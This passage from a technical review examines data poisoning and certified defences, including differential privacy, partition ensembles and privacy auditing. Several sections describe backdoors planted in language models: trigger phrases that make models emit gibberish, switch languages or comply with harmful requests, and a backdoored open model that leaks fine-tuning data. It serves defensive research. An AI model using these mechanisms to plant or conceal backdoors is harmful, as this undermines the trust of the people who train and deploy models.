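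Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested the effects of clipping and noise separately in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They had observed that poisoned records tend to produce gradients that are longer than those of clean records and point in different directions, so they hoped DP-SGD would weaken many kinds of attack at once. They did not compute ε, and some of their noise multipliers were as small as 0.0000001, which is far too small for any certificate.

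Hong and colleagues used a targeted attack from 2018 called *Poison Frogs*. The attacker slightly alters a correctly labelled record until the network represents it internally much like the chosen target. The label still looks right to a person, but a model retrained on the altered record may give the target the same label. Hong and colleagues let the attacker see the whole model and try up to 100 candidate records per target, and counted the attack as successful if any candidate worked.

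The table shows how often the attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 and on Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes. The figures in brackets show how much the defence reduced the model's accuracy.

| Model and attack | No defence | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, one poisoned record | 46.6% | 9.3% (under 10%) | 9.0% (under 10%) |
| CIFAR-10, one poisoned record | 50.0% | 21.0% (48%) | 21.2% (15%) |
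| Purchase-100, several poisoned records | 100% | at least 94.7% (about 1%) | 7.1% (75%) |

Clipping provided nearly all of the protection against a single poisoned record. On CIFAR-10, adding noise did not reduce the attack's success, although the noisy model oddly lost less accuracy than the one with clipping alone.

Clipping stopped working once the attacker could use several records. Clipping shortens each poisoned gradient, but the gradients point in the same direction and add up. Reducing the clipping norm C from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisoned records the attacker needed from 1.08 to only 5.43. Adding noise with a multiplier of 0.4 raised the average to 27.5 and made most attacks fail, but it also ruined the model.

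Hong and colleagues also tested two attacks meant to lower the overall accuracy of a classifier that distinguishes dresses from coats. With random label flips amounting to 40% of the clean data, the undefended model lost 2.8% of its accuracy and the clipped model lost 1.1%. Adding noise as well as clipping increased the loss again. DP-SGD did not help against the attack by Steinhardt and his coauthors. The undefended model lost 17.8% of its accuracy, and clipping at C = 2 raised the loss to 21.7%. The 4,320 poisoned records were copies of only three images, and 3,970 of them showed the same coat. Thousands of identical gradients still add up to a large update after clipping. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic, and a filter for duplicates would probably catch it, but DP-SGD does not include one.

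### Tests on language models

*Amulet* (2025) presents a software library for testing how a defence against one risk affects others. One of its experiments plants a backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter language model trained with DP-SGD at ε = 1 and ε = 8. With 6 poisoned records, the attack succeeded only 17.4% of the time even without a defence. Private training suppressed the backdoor at 67 poisoned records and partly suppressed it at 673. At 3,367, the attack succeeded 98.6% and 97.3% of the time at the two privacy levels, as often as against an undefended model.

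Accuracy without DP-SGD was 95.76%, and private training lowered it by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1. Hong and colleagues' small models lost much more accuracy to resist several poisoned records.

*Amulet* attributes the pattern to group privacy, which protects less as the number of changed records grows. This is consistent with resistance that fades as the attack grows, but group privacy can't explain the resistance at 67 records. At ε = 1, it already allows 5 changed records to raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to 100%, so it guarantees nothing against 67.

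However, the same paper also cites evidence that private models can be more vulnerable to poisoning than undefended non-private models, because privacy and poisoning both reduce accuracy on the same records.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies federated training of language models that answer questions, where the attacker is the server. The server reconstructs information about the participants' data from their updates and uses it to plant a backdoor. Clipping the updates and adding light noise made the reconstruction less accurate but did not remove the backdoor. With full fine-tuning and no attack, this light noise cut the average score of the model's answers from 7.69 to 3.69. The paper does not present the clipping and noise as a practical privacy defence. Even proper differential privacy would not justify a poisoning certificate here, because the certificate assumes an attacker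 who controls a few records and not the training process.

### A defence that averages training images

*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) changes the training images instead of the gradients. It builds on mixup, which trains a model on averages of several randomly chosen images, each labeled with the average of those images' labels. Averaging dilutes any poisoned image. DP-InstaHide also adds Laplace noise to the averages and is provably differentially private.

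Suppose that the dataset has N images, that each average combines m of them, that the noise has scale σ, and that the method produces T noisy averages. When m is much smaller than N, the theorem gives

$$\varepsilon = T \ln\left(1 - \frac{m}{N} + \frac{m}{N}\,e^{1/(m\sigma)}\right) \le \frac{T}{m\sigma}$$

An image enters a given average with probability m/N and makes up only 1/m of it, so the noise can hide it more easily. Averaging m images makes the guarantee at least m times stronger than adding the same noise to single images, by the upper limit on the right.

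But the theorem guarantees little protection at realistic settings. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 averages of four images each and a noise scale of 16/255 of the brightness range, the formula gives an ε of about 210. If the method drew new averages in each of 40 passes through the data, ε would be 40 times as large.

Even this figure is too optimistic, because the theorem assumes that the pixel differences between any two records add up to at most 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if each lies between 0 and 1, an all-black and an all-white image differ by 3,072. Rescaling the images to satisfy the assumption would shrink the noise by the same factor. The experiments also add noise only to the images, but a proof for labelled records would require noise on the averaged labels too.

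The method's success in experiments must therefore have another cause. In one test, the attacker added a small patch to images of one class, hoping that the model would assign any patched image to that class. Borgnia and colleagues compared mixup with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image onto another:

| Training method | Attack success, 10% of the class patched | Attack success, whole class patched |
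|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.6% | 98.3% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 99.8% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 14.1% |

Neither method used noise here, so neither had a privacy guarantee. CutMix worked because it often produces images of the class without the patch, so the model cannot rely on the patch alone.

The paper also shows how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. In a gradient-matching attack from 2020, the attacker makes small changes to 1% of the training images so that their gradients push the model towards a chosen mistake. When the model was trained on averages of four images, this attack succeeded in 5% of trials, but that rose to 55% when the attacker took the averaging into account. The best defence against the informed attacker was MaxUp, which trains on the hardest of several altered copies of each image. It limited the attack's success rate to 20%, and adding noise with a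 scale of 16/255 stopped the attack in every trial. Each figure comes from only 20 trials.

Borgnia and colleagues also report that the gradient-matching attack succeeded 86% of the time against DP-SGD, but they tested a nonstandard version. It clipped the gradient of each batch rather than each record, because their network did not allow per-record clipping, and it added very little noise. The result therefore does not show how well standard DP-SGD resists the attack.

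### Certified and attacked performance in federated learning

In federated learning, a defender can count either poisoned participants or poisoned records, and Xie and colleagues give certificates for both.

To provide privacy per participant, the server clips each participant's whole update and adds noise to the sum. Each participant then counts as one change, no matter how many records they poison. The guarantee also holds if a participant sends an invented update, because the server clips every update it receives.

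To provide record-level privacy, each participant runs DP-SGD on their own data. A changed record belongs to only one participant, so the total ε is the largest of the participants' values, not their sum. This approach assumes that attackers run the training program honestly and corrupt only their data. Otherwise, they can skip clipping gradients and adding noise, as in the attacks Wang and colleagues designed for federated learning under local privacy.

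Xie and her coauthors trained 1,000 models to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and used them to estimate class probabilities. With ε = 0.63 per participant, the models kept 97% accuracy and were certified against poisoning by about 4 of the 200 participants. With ε of about 0.4, participant-level privacy gave a certificate for about 5 participants, while record-level privacy gave one for about 12 records. They estimate that 5 participants hold roughly 1,250 records, but the true figure may be nearer 320, since MNIST has only 12,665 training images of these two digits, or about 63 per participant. Even so, participant-level privacy covers far more poisoned records when a few participants hold all of them. It protects much less against an attacker who can place one record with each of many participants.

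Xie and her coauthors computed these radii as if the averages over 1,000 models were exact. When they allowed for sampling error at 99% confidence, the certificates generally covered fewer attackers.

They also used the theorem of Ma and his coauthors to calculate a lower bound on the attacker's expected cost, and compared it with the cost that real attacks achieved. The attacks included label flips, backdoors, and backdoors whose pattern the attackers split among themselves. The attackers could multiply their updates by 50 or 100 before sending them, but this made little difference because the server clipped the result.

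The achieved cost was close to the limit when there were few attackers. This is partly automatic, since both quantities equal the clean cost when there are no attackers. As the number of attackers grew, the limit fell faster than the attacks improved, and a gap opened. Poisoning a larger share of each attacker's data brought the achieved cost closer to the limit. Xie and her coauthors conclude that stronger attacks or tighter proofs could close the gap.

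They also measured accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with 2, 3, 5 and 10 malicious participants. It stayed above the certified accuracy, as it must if the proofs are correct. It was also similar to or higher than the accuracy of six existing methods of combining updates that are designed to withstand malicious participants, none of which provides such a certificate.

### Using poisoning to measure privacy

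*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) reverses the usual argument from privacy to robustness. A small ε limits what poisoning can do, so an attack that does more than a given ε allows proves that the true ε is larger.

Suppose an auditor trains many models on clean data and many on the same data with one poisoned record, and uses some test to guess which models saw the poison. The test flags 20% of the clean models and 60% of the poisoned ones. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, one changed record could raise 20% to at most 54%, so ε must be larger than 1. The smallest value that allows the result is ln(0.60/0.20), or 1.10. In general, if the test flags the two kinds of model with probabilities p_poisoned and p_clean after R changes, group privacy gives

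$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{R} \ln\frac{p_{\text{poisoned}}}{p_{\text{clean}}}$$

If the auditor in the example had needed four poisoned records, the same percentages would prove only that ε is at least 0.27.

The auditor has to estimate both probabilities from a limited number of models. Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 of each kind and used confidence limits, so the largest ε they could detect was 4.54, even with a test that made no errors.

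Ordinary backdoor attacks were nearly useless for establishing lower bounds on ε. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photographs, the usual attack with a white square in the corner never gave a lower bound above 0.11, even when training used clipping without noise, where the true ε is infinite. Such attacks rely on large gradients, which clipping limits.

Jagielski and colleagues therefore designed an attack that still works when gradients are clipped. The attacker finds the direction in which the clean data vary least, places a point in that direction, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The attacker then inserts several copies of this point. Few clean records push the model in that direction, so even a clipped gradient has a detectable effect.

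They tested two-layer networks trained on 6,000 photographs of T-shirts and trousers. Each measured value below is the best result over three clipping lengths:

| Proven ε | Noise multiplier | Measured ε, same starting weights | Measured ε, random starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.02 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 2.43 | 0.72 |
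| no limit | 0 | 4.54 | 0.79 |

When every run started from the same weights, the proven ε was about four to seven times the measured one. With random starting weights on Purchase-100, the attack gave a measured ε of 0.46, compared with a proven 4. A standard privacy attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training data gave only 0.04. Hong and colleagues often used noise multipliers of 0.01 or less, far below the 0.73 that already gives an ε of 16 here.

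The measured values limit how far certificates could improve through better privacy accounting. If the proven ε is 4 and the attack shows that the true ε is at least 0.89, a perfect analysis could lower the proven value by a factor of 4.5 at most. For fixed class probabilities, the certified radius would grow by about the same factor. Earlier improvements in the analysis of DP-SGD lowered the proven ε by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with the simplest method, and Jagielski and colleagues conclude that gains on that scale are no longer possible.

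Random starting weights are a separate source of uncertainty for the attacker, but existing proofs don't account for them. Without any noise, random starting weights reduced the measured ε from 4.54 to 0.79. A proof that included their effect might give a larger certificate, but the lower measurements could also mean only that the attack works poorly when the starting weights are random.

### Weak attacks or loose proofs?

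Past audits show that a failed attack can be misleading. On CIFAR-10, earlier audits measured an ε below 1 for models with a proven ε of 8. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports a measurement close to 8, where the best earlier method reached about 5. It improved on that method by analysing the results with a fuller description of privacy than a single (ε, δ) pair. The proven ε of DP-SGD is therefore nearly exact for a sufficiently strong adversary, and much of the earlier gap came from weak audits.

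The adversary in a privacy audit can have more power than a poisoner. It may see inside the model and insert gradients directly, whereas a poisoner can only contribute records. The auditor also has an easier goal, which is to detect any trace of a strange point chosen to stand out. A poisoner has to change the answer for an input that somebody cares about, while many clean records may be pushing the model towards the right answer. A proof based on ε alone has to cover both the auditor and the poisoner.

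Even an exact ε would therefore give poor certificates at common privacy levels. With ε = 8, δ = 0 and two classes, certifying a prediction against one poisoned record requires that fewer than 0.017% of training runs choose the wrong class. In *Amulet*, a language model trained with ε = 8 suppressed a backdoor planted with 67 records. An attack designed for DP-SGD might need fewer, but even if it needed only a quarter as many, the model would still resist about 17 poisoned records, which is too many to certify in practice with ε = 8.

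*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) shows an even larger gap between guaranteed and observed protection, although its attack steals training data instead of poisoning it. The attacker publishes a language model with a hidden backdoor, waits for someone to fine-tune it on private data, and uses the backdoor to extract that data. Fine-tuning with DP-SGD at ε = 100 cut every measure of extraction to about a twentieth or less, even though that ε guarantees practically nothing. The model's accuracy on mathematics also fell from 14.0% to 4.6%, so poor learning may explain the reduced extraction.

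Which explanation matters more depends on the privacy level. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with strong privacy and few attackers, real attacks came close to the proven limit on the attacker's gain, so neither better attacks nor better proofs could change the result much. At ε = 8, the proof guarantees almost nothing for a single prediction, so the looseness comes mostly from converting ε into a guarantee for that prediction. How many poisoned records such a model can withstand is still uncertain, because attacks may improve.

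## Why do the certified numbers stay small?

With DPA, half of the CIFAR-10 test images have a certificate against nine changes to a training set of 50,000 records, and better voting methods add only a few more. One cause is the definition of a certificate, so a better algorithm cannot remove it.

Suppose a model learns to label hairless cats as cats from only nine photographs in its training set. Deleting those nine would change its answer, so the answer cannot be certified against nine deletions. In general, if no R changes to the data can alter a prediction, the model cannot have learned that prediction from only R records, whether they came from an attacker or an honest contributor. In a DPA ensemble with 50 parts, the nine photographs reach at most nine sub-models, so "cat" can win the vote only if other sub-models also choose it or spread their votes across several other labels.

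The guarantee from differential privacy weakens gradually as poisoned records are added. Suppose a language model guesses a fact it has never seen with probability 0.1%. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, one record stating the fact can raise this probability to at most 0.7%, two records to 5.5% and three to 40%. With four or more records, the guarantee no longer prevents the model from learning the fact, or an attacker from planting a false one.

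### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit on how much poisoning any defence can tolerate. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean records from which some learner can predict the label with a fixed probability, such as 90%. They conjecture that if the training set has N records, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can reduce any learner to guessing on this input by inserting and removing a total of about N/n records on average. The conjecture leaves the constant factor in this estimate open.

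For N = 50,000 and n = 1,000, the limit is on the order of 50 records. A DPA ensemble that gives each sub-model 1,000 records has 50 sub-models, so even a unanimous vote certifies at most 25 changes. The measured median on CIFAR-10 is only 9 because the sub-models often disagree.

Each input has its own number n. Wang and colleagues point out that a handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than a 6, 8 or 9, so they expect its classification to withstand more poisoning.

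The intuition behind the conjecture is that if N/n records are poisoned, a random sample of n records contains one poisoned record on average. A more careful argument compares two distributions, U and V, that the clean data might come from. Suppose that the right label for the test input is "cat" under U and "dog" under V. Let Δ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is possible to draw records in pairs, one from U and one from V, so that the two are identical with probability 1 − Δ. If someone draws n such pairs, all of them are identical with probability at least 1 − nΔ, and then the learner sees the same data whichever distribution is the true one. To make the probability of answering "cat" differ by τ between the two cases, it therefore needs

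$$n \ge \frac{\tau}{\Delta}$$

The attacker can use the same pairs to replace each of N clean records drawn from U with its partner from V, which changes ΔN records on average. The result looks exactly like honest data from V, so a learner that would correctly answer "dog" under V wrongly answers "dog" here. With Δ = 0.001 and τ = 0.9, a learner needs at least 900 clean records, and possibly many more, while the attacker needs to change only about 50 of 50,000 records.

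This shows that two close distributions make a task both hard to learn and easy to poison. It doesn't show that every task which needs n records involves two distributions at a distance of about 1/n. Wang and colleagues analysed three kinds of task:

| Task | Clean records needed | Share of the data that an attacker must change |
|---|---|---|
| Match k labels to k groups of inputs that the learner can already tell apart | order of k | order of 1/k |
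| Memorize the labels of m unrelated inputs | order of m | order of 1/m |
| Separate k round Gaussian clusters | at least the order of k/Δ | at most the order of Δ/k |

In each case they exclude learners that ignore the training data, such as one that always answers "cat". For the clusters, the middle column is only a lower limit, so the two columns match only if some learner succeeds with that few records.

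Noisy labels can break the pattern. Suppose people label an ambiguous photograph "cat" 55% of the time and "dog" 45% of the time, and the learner takes the majority label. About 165 labels are enough to find the right majority with 90% probability, so with 50,000 labels N/n is about 300. But an attacker would have to change about 2,500 of the 50,000 labels to overturn the majority. The ratio of the number of changes needed to N/n grows without limit as the split approaches 50–50, so the conjecture seems to need an extra condition, such as the right label being nearly certain. DPA is also far from the best defence here. With 300 parts it could certify at most 150 changes, whereas one majority vote over all the labels withstands more than 2,000.

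Most benchmark photographs have clear labels, so the conjecture may still describe image classification well. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier theoretical attack that applies whenever the attacker's goal has a non-negligible chance of occurring without poisoning. The attack replaces on the order of √N records, ignoring logarithmic factors, or roughly 220 for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

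### Learners that need fewer records

If the conjecture is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as its sub-models use the most data-efficient learner available. Large improvements would have to come from reducing n, not from better voting.

Wang and colleagues tried this with AutoAugment, a published set of rules for creating altered copies of training images. Sub-models trained with these copies reached the same accuracy with half as many original images on CIFAR-10, and with a quarter to a third as many on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. Wang and colleagues could therefore split the data into more parts, which doubled the number of changes they could certify on CIFAR-10 at similar accuracy and more than tripled it on GTSRB. They trained each sub-model for 600 or 1,000 passes through its data instead of 200.

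AutoAugment learns its rules from data, and one of the two sets used on CIFAR-10 was learned from CIFAR-10 itself. A poisoned record could in principle influence every sub-model through that set. The other set was learned from ImageNet and improved the certificates about as much.

Knowledge built in by hand avoids this risk. An earlier defence based on nearest neighbours certified far more changes than DPA where low clean accuracy was acceptable. It compared images using a hand-designed summary of their edges. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA's sub-models the same summary, DPA did about as well, so the advantage had come from the summary rather than from how the defence combined its evidence.

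### What happens to rare facts

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained from the start with DP-SGD, at ε = 2. They compared it with a non-private model of the same size and with GPT-2, a non-private model from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
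| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |

VaultGemma reaches 73% of Gemma 3's score on the science questions and 64% on the continuations, but only 28% on general knowledge, where a model has to recall individual facts. The two models also differ in their training data and methods, so these gaps can't be attributed to privacy alone.

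*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data but has twice as many parameters. Each model wrote encyclopedia articles, and another language model checked their claims against Wikipedia. For scientific topics, Wikipedia supported 50.3% of Gemma 2's claims and 39.5% of VaultGemma's. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles on these topics all date from after its release. VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles, but on average it was no more accurate about their topics than GPT-2 XL.

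Private fine-tuning had a similar effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned an older model on about 20,000 articles, including 124 on AI topics, mostly products and models newer than the Wikipedia text in the model's original training data. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about these topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning at ε = 8 gave 31.6%, and the difference from the starting value may be due to chance.

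They also measured how often a model has to see a fact to learn it. They invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y" and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 1311, a fact had to appear 7 or 30 times (the paper gives both numbers), and at ε = 30 it had to appear 60 times. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts.

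In this last result, the noise prevented learning that the definition of differential privacy would easily allow. At ε = 13, a single record may multiply the probability of an answer by more than 400,000. The same noise would presumably also stop an attacker who repeats a false statement 60 times per pass, though a capable attacker would look for more effective records than plain statements.

### A million photographs

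Collecting more data is another possible way to raise the certified numbers. The ImageNet experiments by Wang and Feizi used 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, about 25 times as many photographs as CIFAR-10 and 100 times as many classes:

| Parts (k) | Most changes a certificate could cover | Photographs per part | Accuracy of one sub-model | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
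| 1 (ordinary model) | 0 | 1,281,000 | 52.53% | 52.53% |
| 3 | 1 | 427,000 | 32.88% | 35.92% |
| 4 | 2 | 320,000 | 24.02% | 32.06% |
| 7 | 3 | 183,000 | 18.56% | 25.96% |
| 9 | 4 | 142,000 | 15.40% | 23.57% |
| 16 | 8 | 80,000 | 10.93% | 18.29% |

Obtaining a certificate against even one change to the training data lowers accuracy by at least 16 percentage points. Computation is a smaller obstacle, because the defender can use narrower networks for the sub-models.

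Little of the lost accuracy comes from using narrower networks. With four parts, each network is half as wide as the ordinary model, and a network of that width reaches 50.72% when trained on all the photographs. The further drop to 24.02% comes from training each network on a quarter of the data. Part of this drop may be due to shorter training, because Wang and Feizi fixed the number of passes at 20, so a network with a quarter of the photographs also takes a quarter as many training steps.

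When the task is easier, the data can be split into more parts before accuracy becomes too low. If an answer counts as correct whenever the right class is among a model's 100 best guesses, accuracy falls from 97.03% with one model to 83.17% when the data is split into 16 parts.

Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest useful number of parts as N/n, the ratio in the conjecture, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of records a model needs for the desired accuracy. A defender can estimate this ratio quickly by training one sub-model on a small part, which took Wang and Feizi about 12 minutes for a sixteenth of ImageNet. ImageNet's larger N does not help much because distinguishing 1,000 classes also requires a much larger n.

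If a defender collects twice as many photographs of the same classes, N doubles and n stays the same. The defender can then use twice as many parts and certify twice as many changes at the same accuracy. Keeping the same number of parts instead gives better sub-models but leaves the limit at k/2 changes. The largest certifiable share of the data stays at 1/(2n) however much data there is.

The ensembles withstood some attacks well beyond their certificates. Wang and Feizi put a black square on randomly chosen training photographs and changed their labels to one target class. With 32 poisoned photographs, the ordinary model assigned 70% of the test photographs with the square to the target class, compared with 23% for the ensemble of 16, whose certificates cover at most 8 poisoned photographs. With 128 poisoned photographs, the figures were 95% and 84%. With a single-pixel square and 1,281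 poisoned photographs, they were 67% and 0.35%.

One proposed explanation is that a model must train on a certain number of backdoor examples before it generalizes from them. Splitting the data gives each sub-model the same percentage of poisoned records but fewer of them. If an attack depended only on the percentage, splitting the data would not help against it.

### Trust in the pre-training data

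Pre-training on other data reduces the number of further records a model needs, often greatly. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* used this to certify a system that chooses among 150 software tools in response to a request. The training set had 50,000 records, as many as CIFAR-10, but the defenders could divide it into 500 parts of only 100 records each. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo 2, a pre-trained language model with one billion parameters, on each part. Before fine-tuning, the model chose the right tool 40% of the time, and the vote among the 500 fine-tuned copies did so 67% of the time.

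For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to change at least 249 fine-tuning records to make the ensemble choose another valid tool. This median is almost the maximum for 500 parts and far above the nine on CIFAR-10. However, it appears to include requests that the ensemble answers wrongly, whereas Levine and Feizi count a wrong answer as a failure. The 500 copies also start from the same weights, so they may share an inherited mistake.

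Running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median to 163.

The guarantees are much weaker for longer texts. A model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so the certificate for a token holds only if all the tokens before it stay the same. The radius of a passage is therefore the smallest radius of any token in it. The same paper split a dataset of human preferences into 20 parts and trained a copy of an earlier OLMo model on each. With plain voting, an average of 6.1 tokens at the start of a response were certified against one changed record, and 0.5 against nine. A second round of voting raised these figures to 8.1 and 0.8.

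All these certificates hold only if the pre-training data are clean. The 500 sub-models share one pre-trained model, so a single poisoned document in its training data could affect every vote. If an attacker can change both datasets, the certified radius is 0. Semi-Supervised DPA has the same weakness.

The problem also arises in privacy. Sinha and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee does not cover what the model memorized during pre-training. For poisoning, the assumption is especially hard to defend when the pre-training data come from the public web, where an attacker can publish or alter documents.

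### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents such an attacker needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

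The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other attacks. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% gave similar results once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than the percentage when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours,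 and a subtler backdoor might need more documents.

Certifying a model against 250 inserted documents with DPA would take at least 500 parts and a unanimous vote. The 13-billion-parameter model had 260 billion training tokens, so each of the 500 parts would contain 520 million. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used as their standard, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, one twenty-third the size of their smallest. If the defender instead required sub-models with 600 million parameters, the data would be enough for 21 parts, and no certificate could cover more than 10 documents.

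Such an ensemble would probably resist many more than 10 poisoned documents in practice. The attack that Souly and colleagues tested failed with 100 documents per model, so an attacker trying to control 11 of the 21 sub-models would presumably need more than 1,100, compared with 250 or fewer for a single model. This estimate applies only to that attack.

Recent certificates remain far from this scale. Those in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10, and those for OLMo cover only fine-tuning and preference data.

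### What VaultGemma's ε would certify

VaultGemma shows that DP-SGD can be used for large-scale pre-training. Google trained it on 2,048 chips for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 text sequences in each step. Its privacy guarantee implies a certificate against poisoning, although Sinha and colleagues do not offer one. The privacy guarantee has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens.

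Suppose that most training runs would give the right answer to some question. By group privacy, the right answer keeps its majority after R changed sequences if the share of runs that give any other answer is below these limits:

| Changed sequences (R) | Share of other answers must be below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% |
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.12% |
| 6 | 0.0003% |
| 12 | about two in a trillion |
| 13 | no share is small enough |

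One change here means blanking out a sequence or filling a blank one. At 13 changes, the accumulated δ alone exceeds one half, so the guarantee covers at most 12 changes. Replacing a sequence takes two changes, so the guarantee covers at most six replacements.

But an attacker on the web poisons documents, and one document can change several sequences. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, and a document that long spans at least two of VaultGemma's sequences. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately under the guarantee. Seven copies would affect at least 14 sequences, so one poisoned document could exceed the ceiling of 12. Google sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times. With two copies, a document affects at least four sequences, so the ceiling is three documents even if every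 training run gives the same answer. If 1% of the runs give another answer, the guarantee covers only one sequence, which is less than one such document.

Inserting a document might also shift where the software cuts later documents into sequences, which would change even more sequences. DPA avoids a similar problem by assigning each record to a part according to the record's content. To get a comparable guarantee for documents, a privately trained model would need a privacy unit that includes all copies and pieces of a document, which would require more noise for the same ε.

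The table also assumes that the defender knows how often different training runs would agree. Estimating this would require training a model of VaultGemma's size many times. VaultGemma may well resist more than 12 poisoned sequences in practice, since GPT-2, trained with weaker privacy, failed to learn facts that it saw 60 times per pass. But 250 documents of average length would change at least 500 sequences, and the privacy guarantee allows any outcome for an attack of that size.
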